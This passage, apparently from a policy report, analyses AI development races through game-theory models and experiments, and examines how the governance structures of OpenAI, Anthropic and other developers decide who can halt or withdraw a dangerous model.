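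Critics mainly attack the assumption that rivals will behave the same whether or not a developer stays in the race. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that racing makes opponents more likely to race too, and that people overestimate what the winner would gain. If staying in makes a developer's rivals faster and less careful, the comparison between *s* and *r*(1 − *e*) leaves out a large part of the harm.

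Every competitor can use the same argument. Each one judges its own safety against its rivals' and has an interest in concluding that it is the careful one. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that fear of falling behind could lead officials to accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI. It compares several powers taking such a risk to Russian roulette. If three powers each took an independent 10% risk, the chance that at least one would lose control would be about 27%.

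How much the critics' point matters depends on how far rivals respond to restraint. In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, a firm that can convincingly commit to going slowly makes its competitors slow down too. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, finds that one laboratory's restraint achieves much less than a rule for everyone. Gan models the period between AI that automates machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Three racing laboratories get through this period in 18 months, compared with 69 months under a common rule. If only one of them adopts the slower pace, the other two slow down too, but by less.

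Gan's months and probabilities describe a scenario, and one input, the 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed, comes from a forecasting group's worked example. If the pattern is right, though, a developer that stops will influence its rivals but won't make them stop, and the argument "better us than them" is hardest to rebut when no common rule is available.

### When caution pays

Developers that compete with each other still have incentives to make their products safe. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) describes three: customers pay more for safe products, courts make companies pay for the harm that unsafe products cause, and regulators ban dangerous products or fine the companies that make them. Drug companies also gain by being first to market, and Askell and colleagues think the most plausible reason they don't race to the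 bottom on safety is that these penalties make carelessness expensive.

The rewards for safety may be weaker in AI than in other industries. Customers can't easily tell how safe a complex model is, and sometimes the developer can't either. Much of the harm may fall on people who never bought the product. A very large disaster could cost more than the company is worth, in which case the threat of a lawsuit adds little incentive to prevent it. Regulators may be slow or lack technical knowledge, and companies can move abroad. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) accepts that developers have some profit motive for safety but warns that fierce competition may distort it. It recommends that laboratories work together on safety research.

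Askell and colleagues, who all worked at OpenAI at the time, analysed companies as if they cared only about profit. They did not believe this, but treated it as a worst case because they expected other motives to favour responsible development and to "rarely push against it". Fear of a rival is an important exception, because a developer that wants to save the world from its competitor may take risks that a company content with second place would not. They also note that entering a market late is often more profitable than entering first, so a company that seeks only profit may have little reason to hurry.

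To find out when companies will cooperate, they imagine two companies that can each keep up an acceptable level of safety work ("cooperate") or let it slip ("defect"). One company thinks the other will cooperate with probability *p*. Its payoff is *a* if both cooperate, *b* if it cooperates alone, *c* if it defects alone and *d* if both defect. Cooperating makes sense for it when *pa* + (1 − *p*)*b* is greater than *pc* + (1 − *p*)*d*. Five factors make this more likely:

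- High trust: the company is more confident that the other will cooperate (*p* is higher).
- Shared upside: both gain more from cooperating (*a* is higher).
- Low exposure: a company that cooperates alone loses less (*b* is higher).
- Low advantage: a company that defects alone gains less (*c* is lower).
- Shared downside: both lose more if both defect (*d* is lower).

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that *a* is 8, *b* is 0, *c* is 6 and *d* is 2. Each company will cooperate if it thinks the other is more than 50% likely to. If a regulator introduces a fine that lowers *c* to 4, that threshold falls to one third, so the companies need less trust to cooperate, even though neither has become kinder or more trusting.

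Askell and colleagues point out that enmity between two companies makes losing to the other worse for each, which makes cooperating alone more dangerous. Transparency can help, because a company that can show what it is doing gives others a reason to trust it. A close race makes cooperation harder, because a company that defects alone has more to gain. Askell and colleagues cite OpenAI's pledge to stop competing as one way a company can try to avoid a harmful race when the leaders are close. Such a pledge reassures rivals only while they expect the company to keep it.

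### Models in which the developers want different things

The clearest test of whether motives matter would compare a race between profit-seeking developers with a race between developers that also care about everyone else. The main models from 2026 do not make that comparison directly, but each is relevant to it.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, study two firms that care only about profit. Safety research advances at a steady rate, and there is a risk of disaster whenever the leading firm's capabilities get ahead of it. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. The firms race when the danger is low, but when it is high, the leader stops until safety research catches up, to protect its future profits. At intermediate levels of danger, either outcome can last, depending on what each firm expects of the other. Profit-seeking firms can therefore hold back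 without any concern for humanity, provided that the danger to themselves is large enough and they recognise it.

Fudenberg and Koh say in a footnote that firms would hold back more readily if they also counted the harm to society, but they do not model such firms. They find that hidden progress makes restraint harder to sustain, because a firm that breaks an understanding can build a larger lead before its rival notices and responds. In Armstrong and colleagues' model ignorance was safest, but there the teams chose once and could not react to each other.

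Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues come closest to modelling a race in which one developer has a different aim. They find that a public project that prioritizes safety over speed sometimes improves the outcome, partly by encouraging private firms to be more careful. Adding an ordinary competitor to their model makes the race more dangerous, so the effect of a new entrant depends on its aim.

Gan's model can help separate two motives for racing. Each laboratory races partly to win the prize and partly because it ignores the danger its speed creates for the other laboratories. A developer could have either motive without the other. When Gan removes the contest for the prize first, over 90% of the gap in catastrophe risk between racing and a common rule disappears. The figure is 69% under a lower assumed chance of catastrophe at full speed, 25%.

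These figures depend on which cause is removed first, so they don't show that wanting to win is the main problem. In the 25% case, the contest accounts for 44% of the gap when Gan averages over both orders. That implies that making each laboratory count the whole danger, with the contest still in place, would close about 81% of the gap. So a developer that still badly wanted to win, but took full account of the danger to the others, would be much more careful. The model leaves out harm to anyone except the laboratories, and a developer that also counted that harm would have even more reason to slow down.

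This result looks more favourable to humanitarian motives than the worked example did, because Gan's laboratories compete for a commercial prize, which does not grow when a developer distrusts its rivals. A humanitarian developer may take full account of the danger but also think that a rival's victory would be a catastrophe. It then has a reason for caution and a reason for speed, and general goodwill does not determine which is stronger.

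### Experiments with the race

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited people online and paired them to play a race for money, with each player running a company. In every round, a safe choice moved the company one step forward, and an unsafe choice moved it one and a half steps and paid more. Whoever was ahead at the end won a prize. But each unsafe choice increased the chance that a winner would lose everything, up to 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group.

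Fernández Domingos and Han preregistered two main predictions, and the results supported neither. Participants facing a maximum risk of 90% were no more careful than those facing 60%, and their attitudes to risk, measured beforehand, did not predict their choices.

In an exploratory analysis of 338 participants, people were more likely to choose the unsafe option after their rival had done so. For a participant who was level with the rival and had just played safe, the odds were about 1.8 times as high. Those who had fallen behind also tended to take more risks, but this evidence is weaker than the paper's title suggests. The effect was barely significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another, and the design could not establish that falling behind was the cause.

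The finding that players matched a rival's unsafe moves supports critics of the "better us than them" argument, since it suggests that one side's risk-taking encourages the other's. It reveals little about motives, because everyone was playing for money and a setback hurt only the player who suffered it.

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) gave the same game to AI models and varied the personality of the executive each model played. Switching the instructions from the most cautious personality to the boldest raised the share of unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model, but in the human data, attitude to risk had almost no relationship with unsafe play. The AI models may just have been following a strongly worded instruction. In a separate comprehension test, a small model recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked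 out how a move changed the state of the game only 22% of the time.

A player's attitude to risk is also different from its aim. An experiment would test enmity more directly if it varied how much a player receives when its rival wins, from the full prize to nothing, and if one player's disaster wiped out both players' earnings.

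## Who can overrule the investors

In models of an AI race, each developer is a single player that chooses its own level of safety. In a real company, the people who want to be careful may not have the power to decide. Suppose a developer's most profitable AI model turns out to help amateurs make dangerous viruses, and withdrawing it for six months would cost several billion dollars. Someone has to order the withdrawal, others may be able to block or reverse it, and investors who lose money may sue.

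Shareholders rarely decide such a question themselves. In an American company, the directors are in charge, and they leave most decisions to the executives they appoint. Control over the halt therefore depends mostly on who picks the directors and what the law lets them consider.

| Structure | Who could order the halt | Who could block or reverse it | Who could sue over it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founder-controlled listed company | Chief executive or board | The founder, by replacing directors | Shareholders, with little chance of winning if the directors give a business reason |
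| Ordinary PBC | Chief executive or board | Whoever has most of the votes, often investors | Shareholders with a large enough stake |
| OpenAI | Chief executive, board or the foundation's safety committee | The foundation, which picks every director | Shareholders, though directors must ignore their interests on safety |
| Anthropic | Chief executive or board | A board with four directors picked by a trust and three by a vote the founders control | Shareholders with a large enough stake |

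### When a founder has most of the votes

At Meta, Zuckerberg could order the halt himself and use his majority of the votes to replace any directors who objected. At Alphabet, the founders Larry Page and Sergey Brin together hold a majority of the votes because their shares carry ten votes each. They don't run the company day to day, but they could replace a board that refused to act.

Outside investors could sue, but they would probably lose. Delaware courts rarely second-guess a business decision that directors made in good faith, with adequate information and no personal interest. The directors could argue that a disaster would bring lawsuits, new regulation and a loss of customers. Their defence would be weaker if they said they were giving up shareholders' money purely for the good of others. In 2010 a Delaware court struck down a takeover defence at the classified-advertising site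 Craigslist, partly because the directors had adopted it to protect a culture of public service rather than to benefit shareholders.

A founder with this much power can ignore investors who want the model back on sale and directors who want it withdrawn.

### What a public benefit corporation has to do

The directors of a public benefit corporation can justify withdrawing a dangerous model by citing the public benefit or the people the withdrawal protects, even if it isn't good for business. Delaware law doesn't rank these interests against those of shareholders. It protects directors who make an informed and disinterested decision, unless no person of sound judgment would approve of it. Directors could therefore lawfully withdraw the model, but in many cases they could also keep selling it.

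PBC status does more to protect directors than to give outsiders a duty they can enforce. 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), which summarises a TechCrunch report, says this status protects Anthropic's board from suits by angry investors over its decisions about AI safety. Only shareholders can sue a Delaware PBC for failing to balance the interests properly. Together, they must own at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, shares worth at least $2 million if that is less. At Anthropic's closing price on 20 November 2026, $2 million would buy about 22,500 shares, so many investors could bring a case. People the model might harm would have to rely on other laws unless they also owned enough stock.

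Anthropic has given this lack of accountability to anyone except shareholders as a reason for adding a further layer of control.

In an ordinary PBC, the investors may also have enough votes to replace the board. *Novel Corporate Governance Structures* (Fan and Nguyen, 2025) describes how venture capital firms, which fund young companies, usually ask for board seats and shares with special rights. Sometimes they end up in control. At the startup NetScaler, one firm acquired 60% of the company, while the founder was left with 3%. If NetScaler had been a PBC, its directors could have halted a profitable product for the public's sake, but the investors could then have voted in directors who would restart it.

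Shareholders can also drop the status. Delaware used to require a two-thirds vote, but since 2020 a simple majority has been enough unless the company's charter requires a larger one. The board has to propose the change first, so directors who want to keep the status can block it until someone replaces them.

xAI gave up its status without most people noticing. Elon Musk set it up in Nevada in 2023 as a benefit corporation, that state's version of a PBC. It had dropped the status by May 2024, but this became widely known only when the broadcaster CNBC reported it in August 2025. Fan and Nguyen's article, published in the spring of 2025, still treated xAI as a startup that had built a public aim into its governance. Musk sued OpenAI for abandoning its mission in the same year that xAI's status ended. None of this shows that xAI became less careful as a result, but it does show how little a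 PBC label guarantees in a private company whose founder is in control. A listed company would have to tell its shareholders about the vote.

### OpenAI: one foundation, two boards

The OpenAI Foundation holds a special share, called Class N, that lets it appoint and remove the company's directors. If the directors refused to withdraw a dangerous model, the foundation could replace all of them, even if the other shareholders objected. *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, a critical study of OpenAI and Anthropic by the Harvard legal scholars Fried and Reiter, says the foundation can also veto major transactions.

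The special share is separate from the foundation's ordinary stock. Bracy and Aguilar (2026) point out in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status* that the foundation could sell all of that stock and still control the board. Both belong to a coalition that campaigns for stricter oversight of OpenAI.

Accounts still differ on how much ordinary stock the foundation has. Bracy and Aguilar used the 2025 figure of 26% in July 2026, as did Stokel-Walker (2026) that November in *As Anthropic Goes Public*. The lower figure of about 22.5% has no firm date but is probably more recent, since the foundation's stake would shrink if OpenAI sold new shares. It would fall from 26% to 22.5% if OpenAI increased its number of shares by about 16% and the foundation bought none of the new ones.

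The foundation also has a more direct way to stop a model's release. In October 2025 OpenAI signed a memorandum of understanding with California's attorney general, who oversees charities in the state. Stokel-Walker reports that the memorandum lets the Safety and Security Committee, part of the foundation, demand changes to safety procedures. The committee can also halt the release of a model even if it meets the company's own safety thresholds.

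The committee's power to withdraw a model already on sale is less certain. Fried and Reiter describe it as covering any company actions "relating to safety and security", which seems broad enough to include a withdrawal. But Bracy and Aguilar note that the company's articles of incorporation give the foundation sole authority over "safety and security decisions" without defining that phrase. An executive who opposed a withdrawal could therefore argue that it was a commercial decision.

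The committee would normally step in after someone else had decided. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy for handling dangerous capabilities, an internal group assesses a model's risks and recommends safeguards. Chief executive Sam Altman, or someone he designates, then decides whether the model is safe enough to release. To intervene, the committee has to disagree with that decision and be willing to act.

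Investors would have a weak case against a halt at OpenAI. Fried and Reiter explain that the company's directors must disregard investors' interests entirely on safety and security matters, whereas directors of an ordinary public benefit corporation would have to balance them. California's attorney general could apply pressure in the other direction. The attorney general accepted the restructuring on condition that the foundation continue to operate as a genuine charity, and was investigating OpenAI in July 2026, according to Bracy and Aguilar.

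Most of the people who would have to overrule the company's board also sit on it. Fried and Reiter found that the foundation had appointed all of its own directors to the company's board except Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee. Paul Christiano, who joined the foundation's board in September 2026, attends the company's board meetings as an observer but can't vote there. The overlap is useful because a director who sits on both boards knows what the company is planning. But the foundation's directors would often be reviewing decisions they had just made as directors of the company.

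### Anthropic: a trust, seven founders and the staff

At Anthropic, a separate group called the Long-Term Benefit Trust chooses most of the board. It has places for five trustees, who have no financial interest in the company. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) describes the original plan, in which the trust would choose one of five directors at first and eventually three, as time passed and the company raised more money. It is a "purpose trust", which means the trustees manage it to achieve a goal rather than to benefit particular people.

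The board now has seven seats. The trust elects four directors, and shareholders elect the other three in a general vote. The founders hold 50.1% of that vote, so they can fill all three seats if they agree. If a majority of them can't agree, Lichtenberg reports, the votes of their special share are split in the same proportions as the public's, so the public in effect decides. Otherwise, as Anthropic warned investors before the offering, ordinary shareholders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter".

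Amazon and Google have no say in that vote either, although they held 14.6% and 13.4% of the stock after the offering, according to Zinner's *Anthropic After the IPO* (2026). Their contracts to supply computing power and finance give them other rights, but Zinner found no evidence in the contracts alone that any supplier had used those rights to pressure Anthropic.

If the trustees wanted to withdraw the dangerous model and the executives did not, the trustees would have to work through the board. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, describes the trust as able to stop company decisions. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed before selling shares to the public, describes a narrower power. The trust can elect and remove its directors, but it has no vote on matters put to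 shareholders generally. It is also unclear whether a release has to come before the board, and Kevin Frazier, a law professor at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit requirement in the prospectus that it must.

Just before the offering, the trust also lacked a board majority because it had not filled one of its seats. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a forum post, listed three directors chosen by the trust, three chosen by shareholders, and a vacant seat that the trust had the right to fill. The charter in force at the time let the chief executive break ties, so if the two groups had split evenly over halting a model, Dario Amodei, who held that post and was one of the founders, would have decided. The trust could have prevented such a tie by filling the seat.

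The trust does not have full control over one of its four seats, which belongs to a "designated" director. If the trust picks someone for that seat, or removes its occupant without alleging misconduct, the board's nominating committee can refuse and put the question to a staff vote, 凤凰网 reports. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and another of its founders, sits on that committee. Stock exchange rules would normally require the committee to consist of independent directors, but Anthropic is exempt because the trust's power over the board makes it a "controlled company", according to *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report on KSL.

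The designated seat could decide the outcome. The trust might try to replace its designated director with someone who favoured the halt. If the committee and the staff refused, the sitting director and the three directors elected by the founders could outvote the trust's other three directors by four to three. This may be why *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

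The founders' special share lapses once their holding company has had fewer than three of them as members for 90 days, but the trust's share has no expiry date. After the founders' share lapses, directors will serve three-year terms, with about a third of the seats up for election each year. Public shareholders will then be able to win the seats that the trust doesn't fill, but this will take them several years.

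### Can investors still end Anthropic's trust?

Fried and Reiter wrote in May 2026 that a large enough majority of Anthropic's stockholders could end the trust and remove the directors it had appointed, a power they called a "kill switch". They considered this the most important difference from OpenAI, whose investors have no such power.

The public record doesn't show whether the switch survived the offering. In early October, loops found nothing in the company's charter that let shareholders override the trust. The charter allowed the trust's special share to become ordinary stock only if the trust and large majorities of several classes of shareholder agreed. loops inferred that the switch must be in the trust's own agreement, which Anthropic has not published. Anthropic then wrote a new charter for the offering. Stokel-Walker says that changing the new structure would take substantial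 agreement from several parties, which suggests that no single group can end the trust alone. Anthropic has also planned for the trust's share ending or passing to somebody else. The directors would then still have to follow the charter's provisions on public benefit.

Even if the switch survived unchanged, the offering may have changed who can use it. If it requires a supermajority of all votes, outside investors can't reach one by themselves, because the founders' share leaves them with at most 49.9%. With a two-thirds threshold, for example, the founders would need about a third of the remaining votes, some of which they already have because each also owns about 240 million ordinary shares. Fried and Reiter saw the switch as protection for investors, but the founders would then have most of the control over it. If the switch instead requires each class of stock to agree separately, investors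 could block its use but still couldn't use it without the founders.

### The case that guardians will do too little

A mission guardian is a person or body, not chosen by investors, with the power to put a company's declared purpose above profit. The OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's trust are both examples. Critics usually argue, as Fried and Reiter summarise it, that such guardians will let profit take priority over the mission because they gain nothing personally by pursuing it and face constant pressure from founders, investors and employees who are paid partly in shares.

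The directors of OpenAI's foundation have another reason to care about profit. They can't take any of it themselves, but the foundation's charitable work depends on the value of its stock. Bracy and Aguilar mention a possible valuation of $1 trillion, at which the foundation's stake would be worth $225 billion to $260 billion. If withdrawing a model lowered the company's value by 5%, the foundation would lose more than $11 billion that it could have spent on charity, so a director could oppose the withdrawal for entirely unselfish reasons. Ellen Aprill, an emerita professor of tax law, told Stokel-Walker that with so many people on both boards, "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits".

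Anthropic's trustees have no stake in the company, which answers part of the criticism. They are also hard for anyone else to remove. They choose their own successors by majority vote and can serve unlimited one-year terms, though they must give the board's nominating committee advance notice of appointments. But the founders helped select the first trustees, so the trustees' independence depends heavily on who they are. Frazier called this "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals", though he thought the founders' involvement might also help preserve the mission. Mowshowitz worries instead that the trust looks like a body for good corporate governance rather than AI safety. The trustees in October 2026 were a global health executive, a national security expert, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a physicist. They could judge whether executives were being honest about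 a model's risks, but would probably need outside help to assess those risks.

The staff vote on the designated seat also gives a role to people with money at stake, since employees who own shares would lose money from a long halt. But many of them may have joined because of the mission, and they know more about the models than any trustee does.

Whether guardians do too little is hard to test, because most disagreements would happen in private. Aprill pointed out that companies don't have to publish much about how they are governed. A guardian that never blocks a model may be weak, or executives may be holding back anything the guardian would reject, and counting vetoes isn't enough to tell which.

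Defenders can fairly reply that the alternatives are worse. Aprill thinks the settlement with California protects the mission better than earlier proposals, which would have left the nonprofit mainly handing out grants, with little control over the business. In the Reuters report, Anthropic defends its founders' votes by calling the founders "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". That is a good argument against giving control to outside investors, who never promised to put the mission first. It is a weaker argument against giving the trust more power, because the founders own billions of dollars' worth of stock, even though each has pledged to give away 80% of it.

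### The case that guardians will do too much

Fried and Reiter accept that guardians may do too little, but they worry more that guardians who don't answer to investors and have no money at stake may take a drastic step that costs investors a lot of money and also damages the mission. They call this "Ben & Jerry's risk", after the only company they found that had tried such guardians before OpenAI and Anthropic.

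When the consumer goods company Unilever bought the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it agreed that Ben & Jerry's would have independent directors who chose their own successors and could override Unilever to protect the brand's "social mission". For about two decades the two sides settled their disputes in private. In July 2021 the independent directors announced, against Unilever's wishes, that Ben & Jerry's would not renew the licence of the company that sold its ice cream in Israel. Several American states sold their investments in Unilever, customers organised boycotts, an activist investor intervened, and the directors and Unilever fought each other in court.

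Ben & Jerry's directors had said that selling in Israel was inconsistent with their mission. In 2022 Unilever overrode them and gave the Israeli company everything it needed to sell the ice cream permanently in Israel and the territories Israel controls. Unilever separated from its ice-cream businesses in 2025. Fried and Reiter conclude that the directors cost Unilever billions of dollars in market value, more than Ben & Jerry's had ever been worth, and achieved the opposite of what they wanted.

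Their second example is OpenAI, whose board dismissed Altman in November 2023 and reversed the decision within days, after most of the staff threatened to leave for Microsoft. Fried and Reiter argue that the board nearly wiped out the company's investors and may well have made OpenAI less safe, because several safety-minded researchers later left to start competitors. Two of the three companies with such guardians had therefore run into serious trouble.

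Two failures out of three is weak evidence of a high failure rate, because the sample is tiny and both examples are open to other readings. Unilever's troubles had several causes, so Ben & Jerry's did not account for all of the lost value. In January 2022, for instance, many of Unilever's investors were angry about its failed attempt to buy the consumer health business of the drug company GSK. The arrangement at Ben & Jerry's had also lasted about twenty years before the public fight. As for OpenAI, Stokel-Walker notes that an independent review found that the board dismissed Altman over a breakdown in trust and not over AI safety. If that is right, we can learn little from the episode about what happens when guardians sacrifice profit for safety.

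Both cases could also support the view that guardians have too little power. The directors of Ben & Jerry's failed because Unilever could bypass them, and OpenAI's board failed because its employees could leave. Both groups had the legal authority to make their first move, but they needed the cooperation of people who disagreed with them. The same could happen to a foundation that halted a profitable model. Staff who thought the halt was foolish could join a rival and build a similar model there, perhaps with fewer precautions.

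Fried and Reiter's remedy is a kill switch like Anthropic's that would let investors dismiss the guardians. The threat of dismissal should make guardians less likely to do anything reckless, and investors could remove them if they did it anyway. But the same threat would also discourage a justified halt, because investors would be most likely to use the switch against a decision that cost them billions of dollars, such as withdrawing the company's best model. A high threshold for using it helps somewhat, since a few impatient shareholders could not remove the guardians over a minor loss.

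How insulated guardians should be depends on which mistake would be worse. If wrongly halting a model costs investors some money and wrongly releasing one could kill many people, it makes sense to accept more unnecessary halts. Fried and Reiter would reply that a halt can backfire, as when researchers leave for less careful companies, so an unnecessary one may do harm beyond the investors' losses. Giving staff a formal vote, as Anthropic does for one seat, might reduce this danger by revealing their opposition before they start to resign.

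### A safety committee required by law

Fan and Nguyen think companies should not be left to design these controls themselves. They worry that startups which build public aims into unusual structures may neglect ordinary good governance, and they describe the structures at OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI as full of conflicts. They propose changing corporate law to require every AI startup to have a board committee responsible for AI safety.

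OpenAI and Anthropic already have similar committees. OpenAI's belongs to its foundation. Anthropic's board has a safety and risk committee, whose members in October 2026 were Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. A legal requirement would make the most difference at companies that had not set up a committee voluntarily. Shareholders also could not vote to remove the requirement, as they can with PBC status.

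But a committee of the board is only as independent as the directors on it. If the law applied to Meta, which is not a startup, Zuckerberg would have enough votes to elect the directors from whom the committee was chosen, and to replace them if they tried to withdraw a profitable model. To prevent this, lawmakers would have to let someone else help choose the committee's members or protect the members from removal. They would also have to let the committee stop a release without the full board's consent. The law would then create mission guardians at every company it covered, and Fried and Reiter's objections would apply to them too.

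## How the need for money and staff changes a developer's aims

A foundation or trust may have the power to dismiss every director of an AI company, but it can't make anyone invest in the company or work for it. Developers need billions of dollars and a small number of highly skilled people to train leading models, so investors and staff can ask for something in return. A developer may therefore come to act like an ordinary profit-seeking company even if its legal structure and its leaders' beliefs haven't changed.

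### Amoral drift in a listed company

In *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value*, the economists Hart and Zingales (2017) coined the term "amoral drift" for this tendency in listed companies. They assumed that many shareholders care about harm to other people as well as money, but only harm they feel responsible for.

In their model, a company can work in a clean way or a dirty way. The dirty way earns more but harms outsiders. Each shareholder gives that harm a weight λ, from 0 (indifference) to 1 (a dollar of harm matters as much as a dollar of profit). A shareholder votes for the clean way if λ is greater than (dirty profit − clean profit) / damage. In one example, the clean way earns $100 and the dirty way earns $150 but does $60 of damage, so a shareholder votes for the clean way if λ is above 50/60, or 5/6.

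Suppose that every shareholder has a λ of 0.9, so all of them would vote for the clean way. A bidder who cares only about money can still turn the company dirty. With invented prices for the offer, it works like this:

- The bidder offers $120 for the company, which is worth $100 under clean management, and promises to buy any shares on offer even if most shareholders refuse.
- The bidder also announces that if more than half of the shareholders sell, the rest will have to give up their shares at a rate of $110.
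- A small shareholder who expects the bid to fail does best by selling at $120 and buying back at $100. One who expects it to succeed does best by taking $120 rather than $110.
- Everyone sells, and the bidder switches to the dirty way and makes $30.

The shareholders' consciences do not prevent this, because one small sale almost never decides the outcome, so nobody feels responsible for it. Directors who want to keep their jobs can anticipate such a bid and choose the dirty way themselves. A well-meaning bidder cannot reverse this, since buying the dirty company would cost at least $150 and running it cleanly would earn only $100.

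Hart and Zingales thought this danger was smaller in 2017 than before. American courts had made two-price offers difficult, and common takeover defences forced a bidder to win something close to a vote, in which shareholders do feel responsible. In their view, the remaining pressure came from directors who mistakenly believed that the law required them to maximise share value.

Hart and Zingales also question the common claim that competition drives out good behaviour. When competition pushes prices down, the dirty production method earns less too, so shareholders give up less money by refusing it. But if prices fall far enough, the clean company can't cover its costs and must close. Hart and Zingales note that managers and workers may value the company's survival for its own sake, and so could push for the dirty method. An AI developer is in a similar position if turning down investors'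 terms would leave it unable to afford the next model.

### Staff and suppliers with shares

OpenAI and Anthropic were both private companies with protected boards in 2023, so a hostile bidder could not have taken over either. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, published in the Harvard Law Review in 2025, argues that the two companies guarded against shareholders but exposed themselves to pressure from employees and technology suppliers by giving them large stakes. It calls these groups "superstakeholders". Ordinary shareholders can vote or sell, but superstakeholders can also stop the company's work.

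The change in aims starts with the cost of computing, which is far more than donations are likely to cover, so a developer has to find investors or a large technology company that will supply computers in return for a stake. It also has to hire researchers whom every rival wants. Startups rarely have the cash to match rivals' salaries, and banks are reluctant to lend to them, so they pay staff partly in shares.

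Owning shares gives employees more to gain from the risks their employer takes. Someone who receives only a salary has reason to prefer a stable employer, because they could lose their job if a gamble fails and may gain nothing if it succeeds. Someone with shares can become rich if the gamble succeeds. OpenAI's valuation rose from $29 billion at one sale of employees' shares to $80 billion at the next, in February 2024. Ignoring any new shares issued in between, a stake worth $1 million at the first sale was worth about $2.8 million at the second.

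Developers are also under pressure to keep up with their rivals, because one that slows down may lose researchers and investors to a faster competitor. This threat is more serious than in most industries because skilled AI staff who resign can find another job quickly.

Each new round of funding also gives investors a chance to renegotiate the mission. A developer whose costs grow every year has to keep raising money, and new investors can refuse to fund it unless it changes a promise that earlier investors accepted, whereas a charity that raised all its money at the start could keep to its original terms. The Harvard chapter doesn't include this renegotiation, but OpenAI's history fits the pattern fairly well.

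### OpenAI's capped profits

OpenAI's founders set it up as a nonprofit in 2015 to develop AI without a duty to make money. Murray and Andhov (2026), in *Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost*, report that Musk and the other backers pledged $1 billion. Musk says he gave $38 million, and his direct donations stopped in 2017.

By 2019 OpenAI's founders had concluded that they needed much more money. They created a for-profit subsidiary under the nonprofit's control, moved employees into it and gave them equity. Outsiders could also invest, but OpenAI capped their returns at up to 100 times their investment, and any profit above the cap would go to the nonprofit.

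Someone who invested $10 million under the highest cap could receive at most $1 billion. If their share of OpenAI's profits came to $1.5 billion, the nonprofit would get the other $500 million. If it came to $400 million, the investor would keep all of it.

The cap on investors' returns therefore mattered only if OpenAI did extraordinarily well. Microsoft invested $1 billion at first and more than $13 billion in total. With a cap of 100 times its investment, it could have received $1.3 trillion before the cap applied, though the multiple may have been lower for some of the money. By comparison, Microsoft's 27% stake after the 2025 restructuring was worth about $135 billion, roughly ten times what it had invested.

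OpenAI advised investors on its website to think of their money "in the spirit of a donation". Microsoft had far more influence than most donors do. Much of its investment was probably credit for its cloud computing service, and according to the Harvard chapter, Altman told an interviewer that OpenAI's work would be "effectively paralyzed" if Microsoft cut off its servers. By 2023 the nonprofit's board had full legal control of a business that could not run without its staff or Microsoft's computers.

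### Five days in November 2023

On 17 November 2023 the nonprofit's board dismissed Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with the directors and that it no longer had confidence in his ability to lead OpenAI. One former director later said the aim had been to make OpenAI better able to achieve its mission.

About 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave, and Microsoft said it would have jobs for all of them. Altman was chief executive again by 22 November. Most of the directors who had dismissed him left the board, and their replacements came largely from senior positions in government and the technology industry.

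OpenAI's employees stood to lose most of their expected pay if the company collapsed. Investors had been planning to buy some of the employees' shares, but after the dismissal they began to pull out and considered valuing the company's equity at zero. Microsoft's offer also made it easier for staff to carry out their threat to resign, because they would still have a salary and access to the computers they needed.

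This fits the superstakeholder theory, but money was not the only possible reason to sign. Many employees may have trusted Altman more than directors they rarely met, or objected to a dismissal that the board never properly explained. The Harvard chapter describes its account of the crisis as speculation. A better test would compare employees who had large stakes with those who had small ones or had just joined, but more than 90% of the staff threatened to leave, so there would be few refusals to compare.

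It is unclear whether OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive to protect safety. According to the summary OpenAI published in March 2024, an independent review by the law firm WilmerHale found that the dismissal resulted from a breakdown of trust, and not from concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. Others have linked it to complaints from two senior colleagues, Ilya Sutskever and Mira Murati, about Altman's honesty and handling of safety. Both accounts could be partly right, since directors who distrust a chief executive cannot rely on his reports about safety. But OpenAI never published the full review, so outsiders can't check how the investigators separated distrust of Altman from concerns about safety.

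The reversal is better evidence about power than about motives, because the nonprofit had the legal right to choose its chief executive but could not make its choice last a week.

### The 2025 restructuring

OpenAI decided in 2024 that it could not raise enough money while capping investors' profits, and the terms of that year's $6.6 billion funding round added to the pressure to restructure. In December it announced that it would turn its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation and give the nonprofit a "significant" stake. It had considered ending the nonprofit's control.

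The plan needed the cooperation of the attorneys general of California, where OpenAI has its headquarters, and Delaware, where it is incorporated. After nearly a year of negotiations, OpenAI completed a different restructuring in October 2025. The restructuring removed the cap, and every shareholder, including the nonprofit, now gains in proportion to its stake. The nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, kept the right to appoint the company's directors, and California obtained conditions on safety and on the foundation's charitable work.

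Investors thus got the changes they wanted to earnings rights, but only some of those they wanted to control rights. The two attorneys general could resist the investors' pressure because, unlike employees or suppliers, they had legal authority over the charity and no financial interest in OpenAI. The theory of amoral drift describes this kind of pressure, which is weaker when someone with power opposes it.

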